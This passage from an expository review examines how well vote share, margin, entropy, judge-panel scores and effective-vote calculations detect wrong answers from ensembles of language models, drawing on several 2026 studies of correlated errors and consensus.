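The simplest explanation for agreement on a wrong answer is that a model has fixed preferences on each question and every sample is an independent draw from them. If it has an 80% chance of choosing a particular wrong option, about 80% of its samples will agree on that option. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took each run of 50 samples whose most common answer was wrong and estimated the model's preferences from other runs on the same question. They simulated independent samples from those preferences, kept the simulations whose most common answer was also wrong, and divided the average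 agreement in those simulations by the average in the real runs. A ratio of 1 means fixed preferences are enough to explain the agreement.

On GPQA the ratio was between 0.81 and 0.93. For GPT-4.1, the figures imply that about 86% of samples agreed on the leading answer when it was wrong, compared with 79% in the simulations. On AIME the ratio was only 0.59 to 0.78. This gap may be due to different people using different prompts, since preferences estimated from one person's prompt may not apply to another's. When Zhang and colleagues let preferences vary from run to run, their simulations produced more agreement than the real AIME runs.

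They also collected new answers from five open models, using one prompt and fixed settings: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.06 for every model on both question sets, so fixed preferences were enough. Because both the models and the procedure changed, the comparison can't show which change removed the gap.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of GPT-4.1 mini runs on the same question, with 50 samples in each run. The leading answer differed in 40% of 178 GPQA pairs and 82% of 175 AIME pairs. On GPQA, it differed in 64% of pairs when less than 72% of the first run's samples agreed, and in 17% when at least 98% did.

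Random sampling would almost never overturn a 49–1 majority, so most of those last changes must have another cause. Each pair combined runs from different batches, which came from different runners using their own prompts. The 40% and 82% therefore overstate how often resampling alone would change a system's answer. They also suggest that a lead measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

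**Does the rest of the distribution help?** The majority share ignores how the remaining votes are spread. Zhang and colleagues compared it with *soft agreement*, the chance that two randomly chosen samples give the same answer:

$$S = \sum_a P(a)^2$$

Over all the GPT-4.1 data, the majority share had an AUROC of 0.770 and soft agreement had one of 0.769. For individual models, the majority share's AUROC was 0.61 to 0.68 on GPQA and 0.74 to 0.85 on AIME, and soft agreement's was always within 0.02 of it.

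We can infer little about the margin from this result, because a strong runner-up raises soft agreement. For example, soft agreement is 0.47 for the close contest from the previous section (0.52, 0.45, 0.03), but 0.29 when a leader at 0.52 faces twelve rivals at 0.04 each. The close contest is therefore the safer of the two by soft agreement but the less safe by margin.

### Flags from one response or five

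A system can also get a top probability from a single response if the software reports the model's probability for each option. Sun (2026) tested this in *Reinforcement Inference* on 12,032 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, using one model at a time. The rule flagged an answer if its top probability was low or its entropy was high. The values in the last column for the bottom three models are derived from Sun's other figures.

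| Model | Flagged | Right when flagged | Right when not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61% | 43% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 21% | 32% | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B | 58% | 73% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 78% | 88% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rule flagged 89% of the wrong answers but also 43% of the right ones. With Qwen3-30B, flagged answers were right almost as often as unflagged ones, so the same kind of rule was far less useful.

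The DeepSeek-V3.2 result may also overstate how well the flags work. In history and law, the rule flagged nearly every question, and the model's first answers were right only 14% and 16% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75% and 66% after Sun asked the flagged questions again. A model that can reach those scores should not start so close to guessing, so many of the first answers may have been wrong for some reason other than difficulty. Sun combined top probability and entropy in one rule and did not report an AUROC, so the results don't show which measure was better at identifying wrong answers.

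*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts, giving 520 results. It measured entropy over five samples from each model for each prompt. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Sonnet.

The AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on arithmetic problems, but 0.96 on tasks with a formatting or wording rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. On those tasks, the recorded "answer" was whether the output obeyed the rule, so the score measured how outputs split between passing and failing. A system can measure that only for questions whose answers it already knows how to check.

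Arana and colleagues preferred entropy to the vote margin because entropy takes account of all the minority answers, but they didn't test the margin. Five samples can split in only seven ways:

| Split of five votes | Top probability | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.52 |
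| 2–1–1–1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.92 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.32 |

Entropy ranks a 3–1–1 split as more doubtful than a 3–2 split, the margin ranks it as less doubtful, and the top probability ranks them equally. But the choice of measure could hardly have mattered in this study, because 421 of the 520 results were unanimous and all three measures rank those as the safest. The unanimous answers were wrong 9.5% of the time and the others 61.6% of the time. Given these counts, the AUROC over all 520 results must be between 0.73 and 0.78 for each measure.

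### Panels of judges and ensembles

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) tested multi-model panels of 5 to 17 AI judges on five benchmarks. The judges chose between two options, such as two chatbot replies, and the aim was to find the cases where the majority was wrong. For LLMBar and LLMEval², Ba and colleagues ran five open models as judges: OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3-30B, Llama 4 Scout, Granite 4.1 30B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For the other three benchmarks, they used existing judgments.

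With two options, top probability, margin and entropy rank cases in the same order when computed from the same probabilities. The study therefore compares ways of computing the probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for vote shares, the Dawid–Skene posterior and an equal-weight linear pool. The last column gives the AUROC for SCUR, a risk score that Ba and colleagues propose.

| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong | Vote shares | Dawid–Skene | Linear pool | SCUR |
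|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34% | 0.625 | 0.673 | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19% | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | 17 | 23% | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37% | 0.585 | 0.640 | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21% | 0.523 | 0.546 | 0.553 | 0.632 |

Dawid–Skene beat vote shares on four of the five benchmarks, and the linear pool beat vote shares on all five. The judges' probabilities seem worth keeping instead of reducing each one to a vote. The results for LLMBar and LLMEval² are rough because each trial tested only 83 cases for LLMBar and 40 for LLMEval².

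Many errors remained even when the AUROC was fairly good. Keeping only the half of cases that the linear pool rated safest lowered the error rate from 23% to 8% on MMLU, but only from 34% to 23% on Chatbot Arena.

SCUR adds information that the belief state lacks. It fits a statistical model to the judges' probabilities and predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses. It then measures how close the average prediction is to an even split, how poorly the predictions match the judges' actual probabilities, and how much the probabilities move when the two options swap places or the judging instructions change. Each measurement becomes a percentile, $z_1$, $z_2$ or $z_3$, relative to a reference set of cases, and the score is

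$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \left[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\right]^{1/3}$$

One extreme percentile is enough to produce a high SCUR score. In one Chatbot Arena case, every judge chose the reply the human rater had rejected. The first two percentiles were unremarkable, at 0.65 and 0.48. But the judges' probabilities were extremely sensitive to the order of the replies, and SCUR was 0.97. A flag based on vote shares would have missed this case, because the top probability and the margin were both 1.

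SCUR also had the highest AUROC on every benchmark among cases where at least 80% of the judges agreed. In a stricter test, Ba and colleagues compared each case only with others that had the same pattern of votes. For example, they compared a 4–1 split only with other 4–1 splits where the same four judges had chosen the same option. Vote shares and Dawid–Skene scored 0.5 because they rate all cases with the same pattern equally. The linear pool scored 0.61 and SCUR scored 0.69.

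The study closest to a test of the margin flag itself is by Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. They trained many copies of the same model with different random seeds, averaged the copies' predictions and diverted doubtful cases to a human expert. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and T0, which are much older than the chatbots in the other studies, and every task had two classes. Their score is

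$$c = \left|\bar p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - v$$

where $\bar p$ is the ensemble's average probability for one class and $v$ is the average change in the individual models' probabilities when small random changes are made to the input's internal representation. With two classes, the first term is half the margin. A low score sends the case to the expert.

In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, a system using one BERT model failed to send about 40% of its errors to an expert for review. That share fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with 100, though the larger ensembles also sent the expert more correct predictions. Most of the drop came with the first ten models.

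Banerjee and colleagues found that the margin alone tracked disagreement among the 100 models less well than the full score did. They did not test how many errors the margin would catch without the score's second term.

### Does the margin add anything to the top probability?

None of these studies compared the margin with the top probability on questions with three or more candidates, where the two can rank answers differently. The nearest comparison is by Joshi and colleagues, who compared the margin with entropy for choosing images to label. Good evidence links a low top probability to more errors, although the strength of the link varies widely. The case for adding a margin flag rests mainly on the arguments about stability in the previous section.

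The margin is meant to show how easily the leading answer could change, so counting errors alone would also be an incomplete test. Zhang and colleagues found in paired runs that the leading answer changes less often when the majority share is high, but they did not repeat the analysis with the margin. A direct comparison would flag the same number of answers by each measure, then count how many of the flagged answers are wrong and how many lose the lead under a new prompt or a different set of models.

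None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The closest any came was Ding's check of Claude Opus 4.7, which covered only 48 GPQA questions.

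## Why is simple agreement risky when no answer is well supported?

A vote records only each model's top answer, not the probability the model assigned to it. Suppose five models each give A a probability of 0.36, B 0.33 and C 0.31. A wins the vote 5–0, even though each model gives it a 64% chance of being wrong. The table applies the illustrative thresholds from earlier, 0.5 for the top probability and 0.15 for the margin.

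| Method | Top probability | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 1.00 | 1.00 | Passes both |
| Linear pool | 0.36 | 0.03 | Fails both |
| Multiplying the probabilities | 0.47 | 0.17 | Fails on top probability only |

The linear pool averages five identical sets of probabilities, so it returns the same numbers. Multiplication treats the models as five independent sources of evidence, which widens A's lead. Raising 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 to the fifth power and rescaling gives A a probability of 0.47, so A is still more likely to be wrong than right. Lifting A above 0.95 would take 36 independent models, all reporting these probabilities.

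The vote also looks much more stable than it is. With a 5–0 vote, A would still win if any two models switched to B. But if a reworded prompt moved just 0.02 of probability from A to B in every model, all five votes would change and B would win 5–0.

The example assumes that each model reports the answer it rates most probable. If each model instead picked at random according to its probabilities, all five would agree only about 1% of the time. Sampling each model several times can therefore expose weak support, such as the near three-way tie here, provided that the samples vary.

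### Few or scattered answers

A system that returns the most common answer can do so with very little agreement. If six of thirty models answer A and the other 24 each give a different answer, A wins with 20% of the vote. Its 17-point lead is too large to trigger the margin flag, so this is another diffuse state that only the top-probability flag catches.

*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes a safeguard that returns "no consensus" unless an answer receives a minimum number of votes. The minimum can range from a plurality to unanimity. A stricter minimum leaves more questions unanswered.

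Scattered answers are common when a question has no fixed options. In Ding's AIME data, GPT-4.1's most common answer made up 46% of the samples on average and was right 17% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 61% and 44%. The average share was higher than the accuracy in all six AIME comparisons, partly because Ding counted unreadable answers as wrong.

When some models don't answer, the vote share also depends on whether the system divides by the number of answers or the number of models asked. If three of thirty models answer A and the rest decline, time out or return something unreadable, A's share is 100% of the answers but 10% of the models asked. If the other 27 had answered, A's share could have been anywhere between those two figures.

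These numbers are invented, but researchers do make both choices. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) removed abstentions before taking a majority vote among AI graders, and treated the result as missing only if every grader abstained. A single grader can therefore decide the result if all the others abstain. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) counted a missing vote as dissent, which lowers the measured agreement.

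Scoring choices like these can greatly change the result. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) scored the same 100 human discussion groups in several ways. The rate of full consensus ranged from 24% to 57%, depending on how the scoring treated silent members and final answers.

The better choice depends on why the answers are missing. If a network fault blocked 27 models at random, the remaining three are a fair but tiny sample. If the models declined because the question was too hard, the missing answers suggest that no answer is well supported, and the three replies may come from the models most likely to guess.

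Letting unsure voters abstain can also help. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) simulated 50 voters choosing between two options, half of them right 75% of the time and half right 35% of the time. Each voter estimated its own reliability over 19 practice rounds, then voted only if it was confident enough that it was right more than half the time. The majority was right more often this way than when everyone voted. But with a very strict confidence threshold, many of the good voters abstained too, and the group did worse.

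Karge's simulation involved no language models, and its voters err independently and get accurate feedback on every practice round. A language model that declines to answer may have a less accurate estimate of its own ability than these voters do.

A simple precaution is to compute shares over all the models asked, with "no answer" as a separate entry. This entry shouldn't be merged with the null state, because a model that timed out has given no opinion on whether the proposed answers are wrong.

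### What happens when the models are guessing?

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining many answers improves accuracy when the answers can't be checked against anything outside the models. They used five open models from the Gemma, GPT-oss and Qwen families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. Pooling the five models' answers at the higher setting gave 125 votes per question.

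All the questions had two possible answers. They came from Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (common sense) and Predict-the-Future, a new set of questions about events after the models' training data ended. The study compared five ways to pick an answer:

- **Majority vote** picks the answer with the most votes.
- **Highest confidence** picks the answer given with the highest stated confidence.
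- **Confidence-weighted vote** gives confident answers more weight.
- **Prediction-weighted vote** gives more weight to answers that the models expect to be popular.
- **Surprisingly Popular** picks the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule is meant to find the correct answer when only a minority knows it. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 20% correctly answer "no". Those who answer "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and those who answer "no" also expect "yes" to be common. If people predict on average that 92% will answer "yes", the rule picks "no" because its 20% share is higher than the predicted 8%.

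None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. The table shows the range across models for single answers and for the majority answer from 25 samples of the same model, both at the higher randomness setting.

| Benchmark | Questions | Single answer right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35 | 10–28% | 9–29% |
| BoolQ | 100 | 61–80% | 61–80% |
| Com2Sense | 100 | 52–76% | 28–77% |
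| Predict-the-Future | 100 | 49–53% | 45–54% |

On the forecasting questions, the rules scored between 41% and 55% for individual models, and none was distinguishable from guessing. With 100 questions, the uncertainty is about ten percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a modest gain. Voting can only combine information that the models have, and single answers were right about half the time, so there may have been nothing to combine. The result still shows that a large majority can form without any useful knowledge behind it.

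Two of the other results should be read with some caution. Humanity's Last Exam uses questions selected because leading models had failed them, which helps explain why accuracy was far below the 50% expected from guessing. On Com2Sense, GPT-oss-20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority answers were right only 38.9% of the time. For both figures to be correct, at least 39% of its samples must have been right, on average, on the questions where its majority was wrong. Such narrow majorities should often change between runs, but only 1.5% of the Com2Sense majorities changed between the two randomness settings, so a scoring problem may explain part of the drop.

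Changing the randomness setting changed the leading answer in only 2.9% of cases across all four benchmarks. Agreement also stayed high on questions where the models' reported confidence was low. The problem in the 5–0 example can therefore occur in practice, and drawing more samples from the same models may not reveal it.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when there is no correct answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each string to the models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D.

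Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each picks each letter, and 1 when they always agree. Several pairs scored above 0, and the highest score was 0.35. For two models that use all four letters equally, a kappa of 0.35 means choosing the same letter 51% of the time instead of 25%. The pattern was similar with and without random sampling.

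Kappa corrects for a general preference for one letter, such as B, so the extra agreement must come from models responding to particular strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appears in the string. Models therefore share some defaults when no option is better supported than the others. In the 5–0 example, a shared default that adds three percentage points to A would make the vote unanimous.

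The test doesn't measure how much of the agreement on real questions comes from such defaults. They should matter least when the models have learned the answer and most when the belief state is diffuse, because a small bias can then decide which answer leads.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule based only on the models' own signals can reliably tell a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one. Such signals can still be partly useful. In Ba and colleagues' study, for example, the AI judges' own probabilities helped to separate right from wrong among cases with identical votes.

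### Judging consensus by confidence as well as votes

A natural response is to require confidence as well as agreement. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks*, built a system that does this for groups of AI agents that discuss a question. An agent's "belief" is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. The group has reached full consensus if

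$$\frac{|S|}{n} > \frac{2}{3} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\sum_{i \in S} b_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i} > 0.8$$

where $S$ is the set of agents that chose the leading answer, $n$ is the number of agents and $b_i$ is agent $i$'s belief. The figure of 0.8 comes from wanting the supporters to outnumber the others by more than two to one and to be more than twice as confident on average. Together, these conditions would give the supporters more than four times the total belief of the others, which is over 80% of the whole.

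The group has partial consensus if at least two agents support the leading answer and hold more than half of the total belief. Anything less counts as no consensus. The agents stop if they reach full consensus and otherwise keep discussing for up to three rounds. With partial consensus, the system chooses which other agents each agent hears from. With no consensus, it appoints the most confident agents as leaders. The final answer is the most common one.

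Suppose five of seven agents choose A with a belief of 0.6 each, and two choose B with a belief of 0.9 each. A has 71% of the votes but only 63% of the total belief (3.0 of 4.8), so discussion continues. A rule that required only two-thirds of the votes would have ended it. At 6–1, the confidence condition matters much less, because it blocks full consensus only if the dissenter is at least 1.5 times as confident as the average supporter.

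Deng and colleagues tested the system with seven copies of Qwen2.5-7B on three random sets of 500 questions from each of two benchmarks. It scored 80.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 78.9% for the best competing multi-agent method. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 78.5% against 76.5%. They highlight larger gains of 2.23 points on MATH and 3.95 on MMLU, but these are for precalculus and humanities, the subjects with the biggest gain on each benchmark. In precalculus, plain self-consistency with no discussion was only 1.0 point behind.

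Replacing the confidence condition with the ordinary two-thirds rule lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on MATH and 1.3 on MMLU. The condition therefore seems to help, though some of the benefit may come from the extra discussion it causes. The MMLU differences are small compared with the variation between the three sets of questions.

This rule would miss the 5–0 example because it compares the supporters' confidence with everyone else's. In a unanimous vote there is nobody else, so the supporters hold 100% of the belief whether each is 99% or 36% sure. Deng and colleagues consider it rare for every agent to have low belief, and their system falls back on voting when that happens. A threshold on the pooled top probability would catch the example because it compares 0.36 with a fixed standard.

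### When agreement is good evidence anyway

The case against the 5–0 vote depends on 0.36 being an accurate estimate of how often each model is right. Such estimates can be too low as well as too high. The next table applies the reliability formula from the first section to five votes for A, starting from three equally likely candidates.

| How often each model is really right | A's probability if errors are independent | A's probability if all five always err together |
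|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 47% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.99 | 0.60 |

If the models are right 47% of the time on questions like this, five independent votes justify 90% confidence in A, and the linear pool's 0.36 is far too low. If the models always make the same mistakes, four of the votes add no information. Real panels fall between these extremes. One way to measure where a panel falls is to count its *effective votes*, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information.

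Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two models are each right 40% of the time and err independently. If a question has four options and the three wrong ones are equally likely, an answer that both models give has a 57% chance of being right. With 100 equally likely wrong answers, the chance rises to 98%, because the models would rarely make the same mistake.

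The best evidence for this view comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), in which Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved every problem once, without seeing one another's work. All four agreed on 85% of 500 MATH problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right 76.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the panel's leading answer overall. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 70.2% and 45.8%.

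The GPQA figure is based on only about 26 unanimous answers, six of them wrong. Liu's overall scores are also surprisingly low. The three-model vote in Zheng and Zhang's study, which also included Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 87.0% on MMLU-Pro, so something in Liu's setup may have lowered the models' scores. Because Liu used only the final answers, the results don't show how often a panel is right when all its members are unsure.

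Other studies also find that agreement is evidence that an answer is right, but far from proof. In the GPT-4.1 data that Zhang and colleagues reanalysed, answers with high agreement among one model's samples were 1.2 to 3.6 times as likely to be right, but only 42% to 83% of them were. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), groups of AI agents answered medical questions, and 13.4% of the answers they agreed on from the start were wrong.

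Models' own reports of their confidence can be a poor source for the probabilities in the 5–0 example. A study by the company Lenz asked five leading models to rate claims on a five-point scale from true to false. The models gave 76% of their answers a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10, yet they disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims for which all five gave a usable verdict. Since at most one verdict on each claim can be right, much of that confidence was misplaced, and the disagreement was a more useful warning than the stated confidence.

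Confidence reports can also be missing or nearly constant. When Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence, a program could read the reports on only 39 of 50 GPQA questions and 3 of 50 AIME questions. The readable AIME reports averaged 92%, although the model was rarely right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that weighting votes by confidence raised GPT-oss-120B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80% to 84% but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam from 25% to 17%. Neither change was clearly larger than chance alone could produce.

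Confidence seems to help in some settings. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes CISC, a method that weights a model's sampled answers by the confidence the model reports in each. CISC matched or beat ordinary self-consistency with fewer samples. In Ding's GPQA test, agreement alone had a calibration error of 0.30, and combining it with two confidence measures lowered the error to 0.13. The test had only 50 questions, so this result is rough.

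So a unanimous vote is more trustworthy than the pooled probability when the models were developed separately, wrong answers can be spread across many options, and the reported probabilities are known to be too low. The pooled probability is more trustworthy when it is calibrated, when there are only a few options, or when the models are copies or closely related. To check which applies, a developer can take questions with known answers, find those where the models agreed but reported low probabilities, and count how often they were right. None of these studies published that count.

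## Which wrong answers do the flags miss?

Both flags detect doubt in the belief state, so they miss *wrong consensus*, in which the models agree on an incorrect answer. In one of Liu's tests, four models from different companies separately calculated how many revolutions a particle makes in a synchrocyclotron, a type of accelerator. All four answered 2,500, but the correct answer was 3,536. By vote share, the wrong answer had a top probability of 1 and a margin of 1, the same as a unanimous correct answer.

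Stricter thresholds can't catch unanimous errors without flagging every answer, because no answer can have a higher vote share than a unanimous one. The linear pool can catch some of these errors, but only if the models report low probabilities for their own answers. Bayes' rule makes the problem worse because it treats each extra vote as separate evidence. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

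### What is a correlated vote worth?

We can measure how much the models' errors overlap using questions whose answers are known. For each model, we record 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, then calculate the correlation between these records for each pair of models. The average of these correlations, $r$, is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions.

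Suppose there are $n$ models and each one's errors have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum is $n\sigma^2$ from the individual models plus $n(n-1)r\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)r\right]$$

An average of $m$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the number of effective votes the panel is worth:

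$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

As $n$ grows, $m$ approaches $1/r$. If $r$ is 0.4, even a thousand models are worth less than 2.5 independent votes. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts the random noise to 0.29 of one evaluator's but leaves the result almost as biased as a single score, because it removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

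Now take five models that are each right 70% of the time on yes/no questions, and suppose they all answer "yes". If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and the models err independently, the probability that "yes" is right is

$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5 + 0.3^5} = 0.986$$

With $r = 0.4$, the five votes are equivalent to 5/2.6, or about 1.9, independent votes. Using 1.9 as the exponent instead of 5 lowers the probability to about 0.84.

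This discount only roughly approximates the posterior, because the formula for effective votes describes the variance of an average. The reliability of a unanimous answer depends on how often all five models err at once, which the correlations between pairs don't determine. In the table below, every model is right 70% of the time in every row, and $r$ is 0.4 in all rows but the first.

| How the errors overlap | All five right | All five wrong | Chance a unanimous answer is right |
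|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16.8% | 0.2% | 0.986 |
| Some questions are harder for every model | 41.3% | 7.6% | 0.85 |
| On a random 40% of questions, all five copy one answer | 38.1% | 12.1% | 0.76 |
| Four random models err on 29% of questions, one errs on 34%, and none err on 37% | 37.0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The second row uses a formula from Liu in which question difficulty follows a beta distribution. The last row is contrived, but it shows how little the correlation determines.

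*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes the same point from a classical result in probability and recommends measuring joint failure directly. On the MATH competition problems, all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of questions, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. On GPQA, at least one of the 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. These figures count questions that every model failed, whether or not the models gave the same wrong answer.

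### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the overlap in a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

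On MNLI, the nine judges had individual error rates of 28% to 36%, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. They therefore provided 2.18 effective votes. On the other two datasets, they provided 2.35 and 2.48.

The majority vote on MNLI was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the same judges made errors independently, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. On SNLI and AlphaNLI, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

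All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. If the judges' errors had been independent, more than 99.9% would have been right. The rough discount gives a much closer estimate of about 92%, using 2.18 votes and three possible labels in the reliability formula from the first section.

The panel made 280 errors, 29 of them by unanimous vote. A rule that flagged every item with at least one dissenting judge would have caught the other 251, but it would have flagged 681 of the 1,000 items. Any less strict rule based on vote shares would miss more than those 29 errors.

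Some sentences can reasonably be read in more than one way, and Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed about. This ambiguity explains only part of the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human labels matched. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's worth, to 1.94 votes. In a separate test, where the judges chose the better of two chatbot replies, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

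Kohli then tried other ways of combining the votes. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, below the plain majority, and weighting the judges by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best of these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another.

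*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports somewhat larger gains from rules that also account for how the models' answers relate to one another. Across eight four-model panels on the ARMMAN dataset, one of its rules beat the majority vote by 0.9 to 3.3 points, with the largest gain on the panel that had the most weak models. Better weights can give the stronger models more influence, but if every model gives the same wrong answer, a weighted vote will return that answer whatever the weights are.

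### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

The correlation $r$ shows whether models get the same questions wrong. On a yes/no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, but with more options they could give different ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used existing multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

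Agreement is much weaker evidence when models tend to make the same errors. In the previous section's example, two models that are each right 40% of the time give the same answer to a four-option question. If they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, that answer has a 57% chance of being right. If they pick the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the chance falls to 43%.

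Kim and colleagues found more matching errors among models that shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even after accounting for these links. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. When the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, and these questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. Kim and colleagues' baseline also assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of a well-written test.

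In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with newer models and questions written by law students and legal staff. They tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models missed may inflate this figure, because agreement is then automatic or close to it.

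Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus won't make the answers more reliable, but correlated errors only partly explain why the vote lost to Gemini. The panel also included models that scored below 60%, and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still beat the panel's average accuracy of about 75% by almost ten points, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

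Some of the hardest questions show why models make the same errors. A few asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given, or a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. In others, the right option was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a more specific one. A different model would probably fail for the same reasons, but providing the missing document could fix the first kind of error.

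### When does consensus beat a trained checker?

Liu found a setting in which agreement works well. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared panel agreement with *reward models* as ways to pick one. Reward models, which developers train on graded solutions to score new ones, read and scored the candidates. The panel of four models solved the problem separately, without seeing the candidates, and the system picked the candidate whose answer matched the most panel members' answers.

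| Method | MATH | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common candidate answer | 95.2% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Best of four reward models | 95.6% | 32.3% | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Panel of four models | 96.6% | 35.9% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| At least one right candidate | 98.6% | 53.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% |

The panel matched or beat the best reward model on every set, but none of its leads over that model was statistically significant. It clearly beat the other three reward models on both MATH and GPQA. All four reward models were trained on mathematics, so GPQA was a hard test for them. The panel's members were also large models that solved each problem from scratch, so some of the gain may come from their ability rather than their agreement.

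The average correlation between the four models' errors was 0.47, so by the measure in Kohli's study, the panel was worth only about 1.7 independent votes. Yet its unanimous answers on MATH were right 99.5% of the time. Both results are possible because models can fail on the same problem without giving the same wrong answer.

Liu's formula includes this scattering. Let $s$ be the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. If the remaining wrong answers are all different, the chance that all $n$ models agree on a wrong answer is

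$$s^n \times P(\text{all } n \text{ models are wrong})$$

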